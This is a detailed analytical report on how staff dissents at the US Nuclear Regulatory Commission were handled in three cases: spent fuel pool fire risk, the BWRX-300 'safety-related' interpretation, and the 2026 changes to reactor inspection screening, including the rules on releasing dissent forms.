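Wagner also thought the paper gave the Commission an unbalanced account. In the draft, the staff wrote that benefits appeared to exceed costs "in a few cases" that combined high estimates. Wagner pointed out that this was true of every high estimate. The staff's wording was misleading about the calculations but closer to the truth about the plants, because the high estimate for each group used the earthquake risk of its most exposed site. Even the base case used Peach Bottom's risk, which was higher than that of most plants.

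Donald Helton, also of the research office, made similar criticisms at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on 2 October 2013, according to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*. He had combined the low, base and high cases into a single distribution, using $4,000 per person-rem and no 50-mile limit. He expected moving the fuel would not be worth the cost at most plants but could be at many. He still agreed with closing the issue because he saw no compelling case for a rule covering all plants. He wanted the staff to look at specific plants under another program and to give the Commission a more balanced paper.

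The environmental groups listed Helton's remarks as a non-concurrence. He presented them to the committee only as his own views, so it isn't clear whether he also filed a form.

### How strong were the objections?

Wagner's best argument was that the safety goals leave out most of the harm from a pool fire. They limit the risk to an individual near the plant, but after a fire the authorities would move people away, which would keep individual doses low. The harm would mostly be a huge area of contaminated land and millions of displaced people, neither of which the cancer goal covers.

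The staff's figures show how little the goal restricts pool fires. In the Peach Bottom study, the average risk of a fatal cancer for people within 10 miles was about 4.4 in 10,000 if a full pool had a release that operators failed to prevent. At that rate, a pool could have such a release every 240 years and still meet the goal of 1.84 in a million per year. Wagner made the same point more cautiously, writing that releases would have to happen more often than about once in a thousand years to approach the goals.

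The staff's refusal to analyze cheaper options also depended on the goals. If the risk is already negligible, no change to the pools can improve safety substantially, however cheap it is. Wagner quoted an earlier Commission instruction that the "substantial" standard was not meant to block worthwhile improvements whose costs were justified. Helton wanted the Commission itself to decide whether the goals were suitable for rare accidents with very large consequences. That seems right, because further modeling could not answer this question.

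Wagner's cost-benefit argument was weaker. Plants must have pumps, hoses and sprays for adding water to a damaged pool. The staff assumed that this equipment would fail at full pools but work 95% of the time at pools without the older fuel, which made moving the fuel look more beneficial. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its letter on the analysis, *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013), called the difference unjustified because the equipment works the same way however much fuel is in the pool.

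If the equipment worked 95% of the time in both cases, the benefit of moving the fuel would fall by a factor of about 20. The $26 million in the worked example would become less than $1.5 million, and the $73 million in the high estimate would become less than $4 million, both far below the $52 million cost.

But 95% may be too optimistic after a severe earthquake. In a limited analysis for the Peach Bottom study, the staff estimated that operators would certainly fail to stop a moderate leak in two of the three periods when the fuel is hottest. The National Academies concluded that assuming failure for such leaks was prudent. The true benefit probably lies between these extremes and would vary by plant. Wagner was right that the Commission needed a fuller account of the results, but his objections do not show that plants should have moved their fuel.

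### What must go to the Commission

Under the 2020 directive, when the EDO signs a paper for the Commission, the EDO must make sure any non-concurrence form is enclosed, but can choose whether to mention the dissent in the paper itself. Office directors and regional administrators have the same duty and choice for documents they sign and send to the EDO's office. Wagner's case fell under the 2006 draft, which had a similar rule.

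When a dissent is enclosed with a paper, Commissioners can read the objection in the dissenter's own words instead of a manager's summary. This is especially useful when the objection is about the paper's balance, as Wagner's partly was. But if the paper itself doesn't mention the dissent, a busy Commissioner could miss it among hundreds of pages of technical material. The official who decides whether to mention the dissent is also the one whose recommendation it criticizes.

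The non-concurrence form also became public in this case. A reader found COMSECY-13-0030 on the NRC's website in May 2014 and listed the non-concurrence report among its enclosures in a comment on Atomic Insights' *NRC Commissioners support staff analysis on spent fuel storage*. The NRC does not publish such dissents automatically, and in 2026 it withheld an enclosed one from the public.

### The advisory committee and the environmental groups

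The advisory committee showed little interest in the dissent. After Helton spoke in October, the committee's chairman, Sam Armijo, called the comments interesting and moved on because the meeting was running late. Armijo had already said that if a plant met the safety goals with margin, "you shouldn't have to do anything". Another member worried that people would mistake the high estimates for realistic predictions.

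In its letter of 18 December, the committee backed the staff's recommendation and said the high estimates exaggerated the benefits. It did not discuss the non-concurrence, but it noted that the staff had not evaluated a "1 x 8" pattern, in which eight cooler assemblies surround each hot one.

Diane Curran, a lawyer for environmental groups, spoke to the committee directly after Helton. On 16 January 2014 she and another lawyer sent the Commissioners the letter that quoted Wagner, with Helton's remarks in the same appendix. The groups used the dissents in two ways:

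- **As technical evidence.** They argued that the staff's studies were inadequate and that the Commission would violate its duty to protect the public if it relied on them.
- **As evidence of controversy.** They argued that disagreement "even within the NRC Staff" helped show why environmental law required a new impact study before the NRC renewed more reactor licenses.

The second use relied only on Wagner having disagreed, whether or not he was right. The groups also went further than the dissenters. They wanted the NRC to order plants to thin out their pools immediately, and wrote that staff members had dissented from the conclusion that pool fires did not justify moving fuel sooner. But Helton had agreed with closing the issue, as the groups' own appendix showed, and Wagner had suggested that moving less fuel, or rearranging it, might bring the same benefits for much less money.

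Most Commissioners seem to have been leaning toward the staff's position before the letter arrived. Dillon reported in *A Majority of NRC Commissioners Support Staff Findings on Spent Fuel Pools* that a majority supported the staff's view, or hinted at it in their questions, at a public meeting on 6 January. Macfarlane asked at the meeting whether the NRC knew how much fuel was in each pool and how plants had arranged it. A staff member replied that the agency would get this information from its resident inspectors if it needed it for a particular pool.

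### How the Commissioners voted

Macfarlane marked her vote both "approved" and "disapproved". She agreed to stop studying the five-year plan because she doubted that plants could move so much fuel so quickly, but she did not agree to end all study of how plants should manage their pools. She wanted the staff to study different racks, the 1 x 8 pattern, and moving fuel over a longer period, such as 10 years. The other four Commissioners approved the recommendation, and the trade press reported the result as 4-1.

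In one calculation from the staff's own study, fuel in the 1 x 4 pattern caught fire after 40 hours and released 42% of the pool's cesium, while fuel in the 1 x 8 pattern released nothing in the first 72 hours. The additional cooler fuel in the 1 x 8 pattern absorbs more heat. Peach Bottom already used this pattern, and adopting it could cost much less than moving years of old fuel into casks.

Commissioner William Magwood wrote that the regulatory analysis had not considered the 1 x 8 pattern in detail, "as noted by the ACRS [the advisory committee] and staff nonconcurrences". He thought that if the NRC had known about these results when it imposed the 1 x 4 pattern after the September 11 attacks, it might well have required 1 x 8 at many plants. He proposed that the staff explain in the analysis why 1 x 8 would not increase safety substantially, and tell plants about its possible benefits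 in an information notice.

The Commission adopted both proposals almost word for word on 23 May 2014, as Bavol (2014) recorded in *Staff Requirements*. The Commission also closed the issue of moving fuel sooner and told the staff to consider dropping the pool checks from the earthquake reviews that followed Fukushima.

### What the dissent changed

At least two Commissioners took the dissent into account in their votes. George Apostolakis wrote that he had carefully considered "the views expressed in the non-concurrence", among other things, but he found no compelling evidence for moving the fuel sooner. Magwood used the dissent to support a specific criticism, and the Commission adopted his proposed remedy as an instruction.

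Even this effect may have been small. The advisory committee had also raised the 1 x 8 pattern, and Wagner had cited an earlier committee letter and the draft Peach Bottom study as recommending more work on it. Macfarlane wanted the staff to pursue it too, so the Commission might have given the same instruction without Wagner. By December 2013 the staff were already planning to tell plants about such options and encourage them to make improvements voluntarily.

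Wagner had asked the staff to analyze 1 x 8 as an alternative, with its costs and benefits, but the Commission instructed them only to explain why they had not found a substantial increase in safety.

It is plausible that he influenced Macfarlane, but this is not documented. Like him, she pointed out that some base cases became worth their cost at $4,000 per person-rem with no 50-mile limit, and she thought the safety goals could not fully measure this kind of harm. However, she did not mention the non-concurrence and could have reached these conclusions from the staff's own tables. The same is true of Magwood's comment that it was reasonable to question parts of the cost-benefit analysis because a pool accident could affect a wider area than a reactor accident. Magwood still voted for the recommendation because he thought the safety goal test was sufficient on its own.

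The Commission gave no instructions on the 50-mile limit, the value of a person-rem or Helton's question about whether the safety goals suit this kind of accident. It did ask the staff to report on a National Academies study then under way. In 2016 the National Academies called the staff's analyses valuable but of limited use for judging risk, partly because their simplifying assumptions made it hard to tell how uncertain the results were. The Academies recommended a new assessment of the risks and benefits of moving fuel sooner, including the risks from sabotage and dry casks.

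## The BWRX-300 legal interpretation, 2025

GE-Hitachi, a reactor vendor, asked the NRC how a definition in the agency's rules applied to its new BWRX-300 reactor. In 2025 three NRC employees refused to concur on the letter answering the question because they thought it misread the definition. They argued that the proposed answer contradicted about 50 years of NRC practice. A senior executive rejected their objection after three months, and the NRC sent the letter on 31 July.

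The BWRX-300 is a boiling water reactor of about 300 megawatts in which water circulates through the core without pumps. GE-Hitachi designed it under its own framework, the Safety Strategy, and submitted a topical report on the framework to the NRC. In June 2024 the company replaced the first version of the report because of concerns that came up while NRC staff were deciding what to withhold from the public, according to the NRC's *Acknowledgment of Withdrawal of GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy Licensing Topical Report*. To help answer staff questions about the framework, the company sent the NRC a letter on 10 September 2024, listed by the agency as *Request for Legal Interpretation to Support BWRX-300 Safety Strategy LTR Review* (2024).

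### What "safety-related" means

The definition is in 10 CFR 50.2, a section of the federal nuclear regulations. Equipment is "safety-related" if a plant relies on it to keep working during and after the events the plant must be designed for, in order to ensure one of three things:

- The vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water stay intact.
- The plant can shut down the reactor and keep it in a "safe shutdown condition".
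- The plant can prevent or limit accidents that might expose people offsite to radiation comparable to the regulatory limits.

Safety-related equipment must meet strict requirements, including a detailed quality assurance program. The NRC also has a wider category, "important to safety", for everything a plant needs to meet the General Design Criteria, the agency's basic rules for reactor design. Equipment that belongs only to the wider category still needs quality controls, but it doesn't have to meet the special requirements for safety-related equipment. A vendor therefore has an interest in how much of its design counts as safety-related.

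One of the General Design Criteria requires the fuel to stay within certain limits during "anticipated operational occurrences". These are upsets that designers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as an unplanned shutdown of the turbine. NRC staff count them among the events covered by the definition of safety-related equipment.

### What the redactions hide

The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), the completed Form 757 for case NCP-2025-003, runs to 31 pages, but the agency removed many passages before publishing it. The public can't read GE-Hitachi's exact question, the dissenters' statement of their own interpretation, or most of the old documents they quoted. The agency also removed the name of the reactor in an earlier, similar dispute, most of management's reasoning on the main issue, and some of the headings.

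The remaining text is enough to identify the general subject, because management's answer refers to the dissenters' views on "safe shutdown", the phrase in the second part of the definition. In the letter sent to GE-Hitachi, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Response to Inquiry* (2025), the NRC staff noted that the definition does not include the fuel limits, but that companies have used those limits to help show that safety-related equipment can keep a reactor in safe shutdown.

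The NRC's *Safety Analyses*, a chapter of a 2026 safety evaluation, explains the purpose more explicitly, stating that the applicant for the first US BWRX-300 wanted to rely on equipment that is not safety-related to deal with anticipated operational occurrences. This tells an outside reader why the interpretation mattered, but not enough to check the legal argument step by step.

### A group dissent

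The three filers were Santosh Bhatt and Ryan Nolan, both senior nuclear engineers, and Rebecca Patton, a branch chief. A fourth employee, John Lehning, helped write the dissent and agreed with all of it. The attached text names him, but not as a filer, because he was not in the concurrence chain. He would probably have needed permission to file.

Managers cannot easily dismiss an objection from four people, one of them a branch chief, as a personal quarrel. But the dissenters did not speak for the whole technical staff. The concurrence page of the issued letter has 16 entries, three of them marked "non-concur". One colleague from Bhatt's branch concurred, as did one from Nolan and Patton's branch.

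The comments in Section B added little. Bhatt's supervisor wrote that he supported Bhatt's participation but had no responsibility for the document, because Bhatt was on assignment under someone else. Patton, who supervised Nolan's branch, wrote that she was one of the dissenters and agreed with the non-concurrence. Victor Cusumano, a deputy division director commenting for the next level up, wrote only that he had read and understood the non-concurrence.

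Patton was in the chain in her own right, so it made sense for her to file. But her filing meant that nobody gave an independent opinion of Nolan's argument at the stage meant to provide it. Management later thanked the supervisors for their "additional analysis", although the three comments contain almost none.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 September 2024 | GE-Hitachi sends its question |
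| 10 to 14 March 2025 | Bhatt, Patton and Nolan record that they do not concur |
| 21 March | Original date of the written dissent |
| 16 April | Date on Form 757 |
| 11 June | The General Counsel's office has no legal objection to the letter, but sends comments |
| 13 June | The dissenters update their text |
| 14 July | Management rejects the non-concurrence |
| 31 July | The NRC issues the letter |

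After filing the form, and before the decision, the dissenters met several times with the division that had written the letter. They proposed changes to the letter, and the division's managers considered them.

### The dissenters' case

The dissenters said managers in the Division of New and Renewed Licenses had told the technical staff to draft a response with a particular conclusion. The dissenters thought that the conclusion was wrong and that the NRC was using the wrong procedure to reach it.

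Their main argument was that the NRC had interpreted the definition consistently. They traced its interpretation through a 1975 letter to General Electric, work on a generic safety issue in 1978, evaluations of older plants, the fire protection rule, and the technical specifications that set plants' operating limits. They added that staff had repeatedly explained this position to GE-Hitachi in earlier discussions.

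GE-Hitachi had listed several plants where, it argued, the NRC had already approved its approach. The dissenters checked these examples and some others, and found none of them compelling. They also cited a recent decision from another reactor review, in which managers had resolved a similar staff dissent and written the result into the final safety evaluation. The dissenters quoted both the decision and the evaluation, and argued that the new letter contradicted them.

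They also objected to the procedure. NRC staff may apply the regulations, they wrote, but have no authority to change or reinterpret them. They argued that a new interpretation affecting every operating reactor needed a formal rulemaking, with public notice, public comment and a cost-benefit analysis. Issuing it in a letter to one company would make it hard to acknowledge the wider effects openly, "let alone assess them".

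The dissenters also cited NRC guidance that a relaxed requirement must still protect the public adequately, which typically means that safety decreases only very slightly, if at all. They had no basis for believing that managers had checked this.

The non-concurring staff suggested that an applicant could ask for exemptions from particular requirements or develop a different measure for judging the safety analysis. They were not trying to block the reactor. An exemption could have given GE-Hitachi's customers much of what they wanted, while requiring a justification for each reactor and leaving the general interpretation unchanged.

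### Who answered

Greg Bowman, an executive in the reactor office, decided the case as NCP approver. Michele Sampson, who directed the division that wrote the letter, was the document signer. Under the pre-2020 process, Sampson would normally have made the decision herself, so the dissenters got a more independent reviewer.

Bowman and the coordinator, Manny Sayoc, still worked in the same office as Sampson. For an outside perspective, Bowman had an assessment from an expert in the NRC's research office and a review of the letter by the agency's lawyers. The form does not include the expert's assessment, so it isn't clear whether he agreed with every part of the decision.

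Bowman's name is not among the concurrences on the issued letter, although the approver should be in the concurrence chain. His decision on the non-concurrence is on the form.

### How complete was the answer?

Bowman's answer has five parts, which match the headings of the dissenters' discussion. Most of the other parts depend on the first, which is about what the definition means. He wrote that he had thoroughly reviewed the regulation's history and concluded that the regulation allowed the flexibility described in the letter.

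This is the longest part of the answer, and the NRC removed most of it from the public version. Section C should make sense to an independent reader. It may make sense to an NRC employee who has the full form, but the public can't tell how Bowman dealt with the 1975 letter or the other documents.

Bowman wrote that he did not need to examine past licensing decisions in detail. Companies sometimes choose stricter criteria than the rules require, for example to simplify their applications or plant operations. Their choice does not prevent another company from using all the flexibility the rules allow.

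That is correct, but it only partly answers the objection. The dissenters had cited the NRC's own statements about what the definition meant, as well as companies' choices. A company's voluntary caution cannot explain how the agency described a requirement. Bowman may have addressed this in the missing text.

In the issued letter, the NRC staff wrote that they had not relied on the precedents GE-Hitachi cited and did not endorse their relevance. The dissenters' detailed criticism of those precedents therefore did not change the outcome, but GE-Hitachi did not get the NRC to accept them either.

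Bowman had also made the recent decision that the dissenters cited. He wrote that it depended on the circumstances of that review and should not set a precedent. The visible text does not explain how those circumstances differed. Companies and NRC staff will find it harder to predict how the agency will apply a rule if they cannot rely on decades of practice or on a recent decision by the same official. The dissenters had made a similar complaint, that the letter made regulation less reliable. Bowman replied that his decision was fully consistent with the Principles of Good Regulation because it rested on the requirements and their history.

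He addressed the rulemaking argument indirectly, by denying that he was relaxing a requirement. That would be correct if the rule had always allowed this flexibility. The law also favored the agency more than the dissenters suggested. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, does not require public notice and comment for interpretive rules, which explain what an existing regulation means. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency can also change such an interpretation without notice and comment.

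The dissenters therefore needed to show that the letter changed the regulation itself, which is harder than showing that it departed from an old interpretation. But Bowman did not make this argument in the visible parts of his answer. He said that lawyers had checked the letter against the law but did not explain why they thought a rulemaking was unnecessary.

The weakest answer was to the dissenters' objection about the rest of the industry. They wanted an assessment of what would happen if operating reactors used the new interpretation. Bowman repeated that the regulations allowed more flexibility than many plants had used, and wrote that the NRC would consider future requests on their merits. Reviewing requests individually might catch an unsafe change at one plant, but it would not estimate the combined effect of similar changes at many plants.

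The suggestion of exemptions seems not to have been answered separately, although it was in the summary of issues. If Bowman's interpretation was right, GE-Hitachi did not need an exemption, but a sentence explaining this would have helped, because the exemption was the dissenters' main practical alternative.

### The letter GE-Hitachi received

Bowman concluded that the letter needed no change, and the dissenters continued to non-concur. However, the letter was titled a response to a "request for legal interpretation" on the form and a "staff response to inquiry" when issued. The public documents do not show who changed the title or when.

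The new title is more accurate because, under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.3, an employee's interpretation generally does not bind the Commission unless it is a written interpretation by the General Counsel. The dissenters had objected that the letter was outside the process for interpreting regulations. The agency partly met that objection by presenting the letter as the staff's views, whether or not the dissent prompted the change.

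Under the letter's conditions, GE-Hitachi would have to show that safety-related equipment alone could meet every part of the definition, including during anticipated operational occurrences. The staff added that the letter was not a finding that the BWRX-300 was safe and that they would evaluate the design in later licensing reviews.

### The interpretation in use at Clinch River

The first of those reviews had already begun. In May 2025, while the non-concurrence was pending, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, applied for a permit to build a BWRX-300 at its Clinch River site in Tennessee. In its safety evaluation for the permit, the NRC staff cited the July 2025 letter and concluded that relying on equipment that is not safety-related for anticipated operational occurrences "can be acceptable".

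The Safety Strategy divides a plant's protection into successive "defense lines". The second line, which is not safety-related, normally handles an upset. If it fails, the safety-related third line takes over. TVA classified each combination of an upset and a failure by how often it would happen:

*frequency of the combination = frequency of the upset × chance that the second line fails*

Suppose an upset happens once every 10 years, and the second line meets its target of failing no more than once in 100 attempts. The two would then happen together about once in 1,000 years. Under TVA's scheme, any event rarer than once in 100 years counts as an accident instead of an ordinary upset, so the plant has to meet less strict criteria.

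The staff accepted this only with reservations. They noted that the method could systematically push events into categories for less frequent events, and that under NRC rules an ordinary upset still counts as an ordinary upset even if the second line fails. They wanted every such upset analyzed twice, once with the second line working and once with only the plant's safety-related equipment available.

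TVA's two analyses of the loss of the turbine show why this matters. In the first, the plant sends steam around the turbine to the condenser, using equipment from the second line. In the second, this equipment fails and the safety-related isolation condensers remove the heat. TVA stated elsewhere in its application that the isolation condensers were the only system needed to remove leftover heat and keep the fuel within its limits. But it compared the results of the second analysis with the accident criteria, not with those limits.

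The staff concluded that TVA had not yet demonstrated its claim, but they found enough evidence that the isolation condensers could remove the heat. They left the full proof for the operating license, which TVA needs before it can run the plant.

The NRC staff found other gaps in the case for the second line. TVA's calculations mostly used normal operating values, with too little allowance for variation and uncertainty. When the staff asked for a more conservative calculation, TVA replied that it had followed the Safety Strategy, which the NRC had not approved. The staff also could not tell which of three battery systems supported some of the second line's functions. These problems suggest that the letter's conditions will take a lot of work to meet, though they do not show that the letter misread the definition.

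The evaluation also provides some public evidence about past practice. In the NRC's standard review guidance, only safety-related equipment handles anticipated operational occurrences, and TVA acknowledged that it was not following this part of the guidance. That supports the dissenters' claim that the agency had normally expected something stricter, but it does not refute Bowman, because guidance describes one acceptable way to meet a rule and can be stricter than the rule.

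The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the different treatment of these upsets a "notable issue" in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026). It saw a potentially broader problem when a new method conflicts with detailed regulations "or their past interpretations". But it liked the Safety Strategy, encouraged reasonable flexibility, and supported the permit. It expected the NRC to resolve the issue at the operating license stage.

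The NRC issued the construction permit in September 2026 after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). TVA had not announced a construction date. It described the permit as a "repeatable licensing pathway" for future BWRX-300 applicants. Blue Energy submitted the first part of an application for a BWRX-300 in Texas the same month. If Blue Energy and future applicants follow TVA's approach, the interpretation will affect several reactors without a rulemaking, even if no operating plant ever uses it.

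## Reactor inspection criteria, 2026, and the rules on public release

The NRC published a heavily redacted version of the BWRX-300 dissent but does not appear to have published any of NCP-2025-006, a dissent about which problems inspectors should write up in their public reports. The EDO enclosed this dissent with SECY-26-0014, a February 2026 paper to the Commission that proposed cutting routine inspections of nuclear plants and changing the test for reporting what inspectors find. The Commission approved most of the proposal on 25 March 2026. Almost everything the public knows about the dissenter's argument comes from one sentence in a Commissioner's vote.

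### Who decides what the public can read

A dissenter can use Form 757 to request the form's publication. Under the NRC's 2020 directive, the NCP coordinator confirms at the end of the case that the dissenter still wants this and organizes a review of what the agency can release. Managers then decide whether to publish the form and what to redact, following the agency's general rules on sensitive material, such as companies' proprietary information. The General Counsel's office must also agree to publication if the form contains legal advice or otherwise involves NRC lawyers, as the BWRX-300 form probably did.

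One sentence in the directive's handbook lets managers decide whether to release the form, whatever the dissenter prefers, but the next paragraph keeps the form non-public if the dissenter doesn't want it released. The most natural reading is that a dissenter can normally stop the agency from releasing the form on its own initiative but can't force the agency to publish it.

The form also stays internal if the dissenter discontinued the case or never asked for a written evaluation.

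"Internal" normally means that any NRC employee can read the form, though managers may restrict access to sensitive forms. The Differing Views Program manager lists closed cases, including non-public ones, on an internal website. The agency must keep the form for as long as it keeps the document.

Anyone can request an internal form under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to federal records. The agency must then consider releasing it, so a dissenter cannot count on privacy. However, the Act lets agencies withhold several kinds of information, including some internal advice.

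### Telling commenters and licensing boards

When the NRC seeks public comment on a document, such as a proposed rule, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the document has a public non-concurrence, the notice must mention it and give the number readers need to find the form. The same requirement applies to the final version. The NCP approver may add a summary of the dispute.

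This helps commenters only if managers have already published the form. If they have not, staff and managers must consult the Director of the Office of Enforcement about whether to discuss the technical issues in the notice. Commenters might therefore never learn that an engineer who worked on a proposed rule disagreed with it.

If a dissent is relevant to a case before a licensing board, a panel that hears challenges to licenses, the approver must also consult the agency's lawyers and decide whether to notify the board. Suppose a local group has challenged the diesel generator amendment because of storms. The electrical engineer's objection would be relevant, but the approver might have recently rejected it, and telling the board could help the group's case. The requirement to consult lawyers provides some protection against a self-serving decision. If the board calls the engineer to testify,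 she can ask the General Counsel's office for help, although lawyers from that office may be defending the amendment.

### Minor or more than minor?

The Reactor Oversight Process, which dates from 2000, is the NRC's program for inspecting and assessing operating reactors. Inspectors often discover that a company has failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, and that it could have foreseen and prevented the failure. If the NRC decides that the problem is "more than minor", it becomes a "finding". Inspectors document the finding in a report and give it a color: green for very low safety significance, then white, yellow and red as significance increases. According to the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), companies must also correct minor violations, but inspectors do not routinely document them.

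The old test left a lot to the inspector's judgment. One question was whether a problem could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event", a phrase the inspection manual did not define. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, a public enclosure to SECY-26-0014, explains that even inspectors with similar training and experience could interpret such terms differently.

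The new test is mainly about whether the problem had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or equipment that could not do its job. In an invented example, an inspector finds an error in the calculations for a backup cooling pump. The results under the new test follow the summary in an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

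| What the error means for the pump | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pump clearly has enough capacity anyway | Minor or green, depending on the inspector's judgment | Minor |
| The company must change a procedure or redo its analysis to show that the pump can do its job | Probably green | Green |
| The pump could not have done its job | Green or more serious | Green or more serious |

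Under the old test, the first and third rows could both produce a green finding. The staff argued that this confused the public, because a harmless arithmetic mistake could look the same as a pump that didn't work. They were right that this is a problem, and the new test should reduce it.

The drawback of the new test is that most harmless errors would appear in the company's own records and not as NRC findings. One such error may mean nothing, but ten in a year could be an early warning that a plant's engineers have become careless. Benney (2025) recorded in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Rebaselining Public Meeting* that many green findings might become minor, particularly calculation errors that do not stop equipment from working.

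### The inspections that would go

The two proposals in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0014, 2026) were the change to the test and a cut in baseline inspections, which the agency carries out at every plant. Together with changes the agency had already made, the cut would reduce these inspections from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year at a typical site, or by 38%.

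The staff's main argument was that plants had become safer. Since 2020 there had been about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns per year as in the program's first five years. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000. These figures are good reasons to think the plants have improved, but they come from a period when the NRC was inspecting the plants more heavily, so they don't show how the plants would perform with fewer inspections.

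One proposed cut, important for understanding the dissent, was to the team inspections held at each plant every two years. The teams checked how well the company found and fixed its own problems. The staff wanted to end these routine visits and give more of the work to the resident inspectors, while letting regional offices send a team if they saw signs of trouble. The procedure for checking how companies handle problems had produced 972 findings in ten years. Twelve were white, and none of those came from a team visit.

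Crowell thought this argument misrepresented the purpose of the visits (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). A team checks whether the company's system for correcting problems works, so that small problems do not become white findings. Successful visits might therefore produce few serious findings.

### What the public knows about the dissent

The staff described the non-concurrence in two sentences of the 31-page paper. They wrote that they had considered an "alternative view" about the screening test, and that a non-public enclosure contained the dissent and the decision maker's answer. Nuclear News did not mention the dissent in its February 2026 article on the proposal.

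On the paper's concurrence page, the only entry marked "non-concur" is that of J. Geissner of Region III, the NRC's Midwestern office. The other three regions concurred. The entry may indicate who filed NCP-2025-006, but the staff did not name that person, and other employees may have joined the dissent. An objection from a regional office matters because its inspectors would have to use the new test.

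It is also unclear who answered the dissent. The director of the reactor office would normally do so for a paper that the EDO signs, and the concurrence page appears to list Greg Bowman, who rejected the BWRX-300 dissent, as director. But a deputy EDO could also have answered it.

Crowell gave the only public account of the argument. He cited a "staff differing view associated with this paper", which is almost certainly the non-concurrence. By his account, the staff view was that the new test and the end of the team visits would together be a major departure from the NRC's graduated approach to oversight, and that problems might go unnoticed and uncorrected until they led to something more serious.

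The dissent seems to have been broader than the staff's description suggested. It was partly about how two changes would interact. The NRC would document fewer small problems, and so depend more on each company's system for correcting them, but it would also stop sending a team to check that system.

The staff answered this general concern in public, though not as a response to the dissent. They argued that oversight would still be adequate because the NRC would inspect engineering work every year, check during every inspection how companies handled problems, keep its resident inspectors, and still cover all the same subjects. They also acknowledged in the paper that fewer inspections could delay the discovery of "underlying precursors to degraded safety performance".

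According to the staff, colleagues' views had already improved the test while they were developing it:

- An earlier version would have left out some cases of inoperable equipment. The final version covered all of them.
- With agreement from headquarters, inspectors could still document unusual or recurring problems and large losses of safety margin.
- Inspectors could list the company's records of important corrections in their public reports, so that later inspectors could follow up on problems that no longer counted as findings.

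The dissenter may have prompted some of these changes, either through the form or in earlier discussions. An outside reader can't tell whether this happened, because the staff credited "diverse perspectives" in general.

### The Commission kept the team visits

The Commission approved the new test but did not let the staff end the team visits. In its decision memo of 25 March 2026, it told the staff to send a team every three years, with two fewer members, to look only at the company's system for correcting problems.

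This fits the dissenter's concern about the two changes together, but the dissent may not have caused it. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* noted that the Commission had considered these inspections several times in the past seven years and that Wright still believed in the team approach. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* and *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) also favored keeping the visits. None of the three mentioned the dissent. Crowell did, and he supported the plan Wright and Weaver had proposed. He also voted for the new test because he thought years of training and clarification had failed to make the old one consistent.

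On engineering inspections, the Commission went further than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted a 175-hour inspection every year and listed it first in their public argument that the combined changes were safe. The Commission made it once every three years, although Crowell and Marzano had wanted to keep it annual. That averages about 58 hours a year, 117 fewer than the staff proposed. The team visits that the Commission kept add back only about 35 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*. The vote therefore weakened the staff's answer to concerns about the combined changes, at least on engineering.

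The new test took effect on 18 May 2026. If NRC staff disagree about how to classify a problem, they must now take it to a review board, and the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight must approve the result. This should make decisions more consistent between regions. But it also gives the final decision to the division that drafted the proposal, which may not reassure a regional inspector who thinks the test is too narrow.

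Marzano had wanted the staff to ensure that public reports explained how companies corrected violations NRC inspectors identified. Under the new manual chapter, inspectors "may" list the relevant records for minor violations. If they often choose not to, later inspectors and the public will find it harder to track these problems.

The Commission also ordered a review of the combined effects of these and other regulatory changes. The reviewers could eventually test the dissenter's prediction by checking whether serious problems after May 2026 followed smaller warnings that the NRC no longer documented. They would need the companies' own records to do this properly, because the new test removes many of those warnings from the NRC's findings.

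### Why is the dissent still secret?

The NRC has not given a public reason for withholding the dissent. The first page of SECY-26-0014 carried a notice that the agency would release the paper within 10 working days, except for the enclosure with the dissent. The paper came out on 18 February 2026 and the voting record on 26 March, but there still appears to be no public copy of the form.

The dissenter may not have asked for publication, in which case the form would normally stay internal, or managers may have refused a request. The form might contain sensitive information, since the new test also covers plant security, but managers could probably have redacted those parts, as they did with the BWRX-300 form. Managers might also have wanted to keep an internal debate private until the Commission had voted, but that reason would have been much weaker after 25 March.

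Without the form, an outside reader can't judge how well management answered the dissent. The BWRX-300 form was frustrating to read, but it at least showed which objections Bowman addressed and which he didn't. For NCP-2025-006, the public does not know what alternatives the dissenter proposed, what evidence they had, or whether the staff changed anything in response. A Freedom of Information Act request might yield some of this information.

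Dissents about later changes to the oversight program may be even harder to find. In early 2026, the Commission decided that the staff can make most such changes without a vote. The staff can inform the Commissioners before or after a change, through an information paper or a note to their assistants. These notes are not always public, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. If the staff use a note and there is no vote, the public may see neither the dissent nor a Commissioner's comments on it.

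### Draft rules and White House review

A separate change has reduced what the NRC publishes about its rules. In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies such as the NRC. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, carries out the review, as it had long done for rules from most other federal agencies.

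Greenwald (2026), the president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wrote that this office was restricting what the NRC could share. The agency no longer published the draft proposed rules and draft final rules that staff sent to the Commission, or the Commissioners' votes on them. She considered this a risk to public trust in the agency, which had published these documents for decades.

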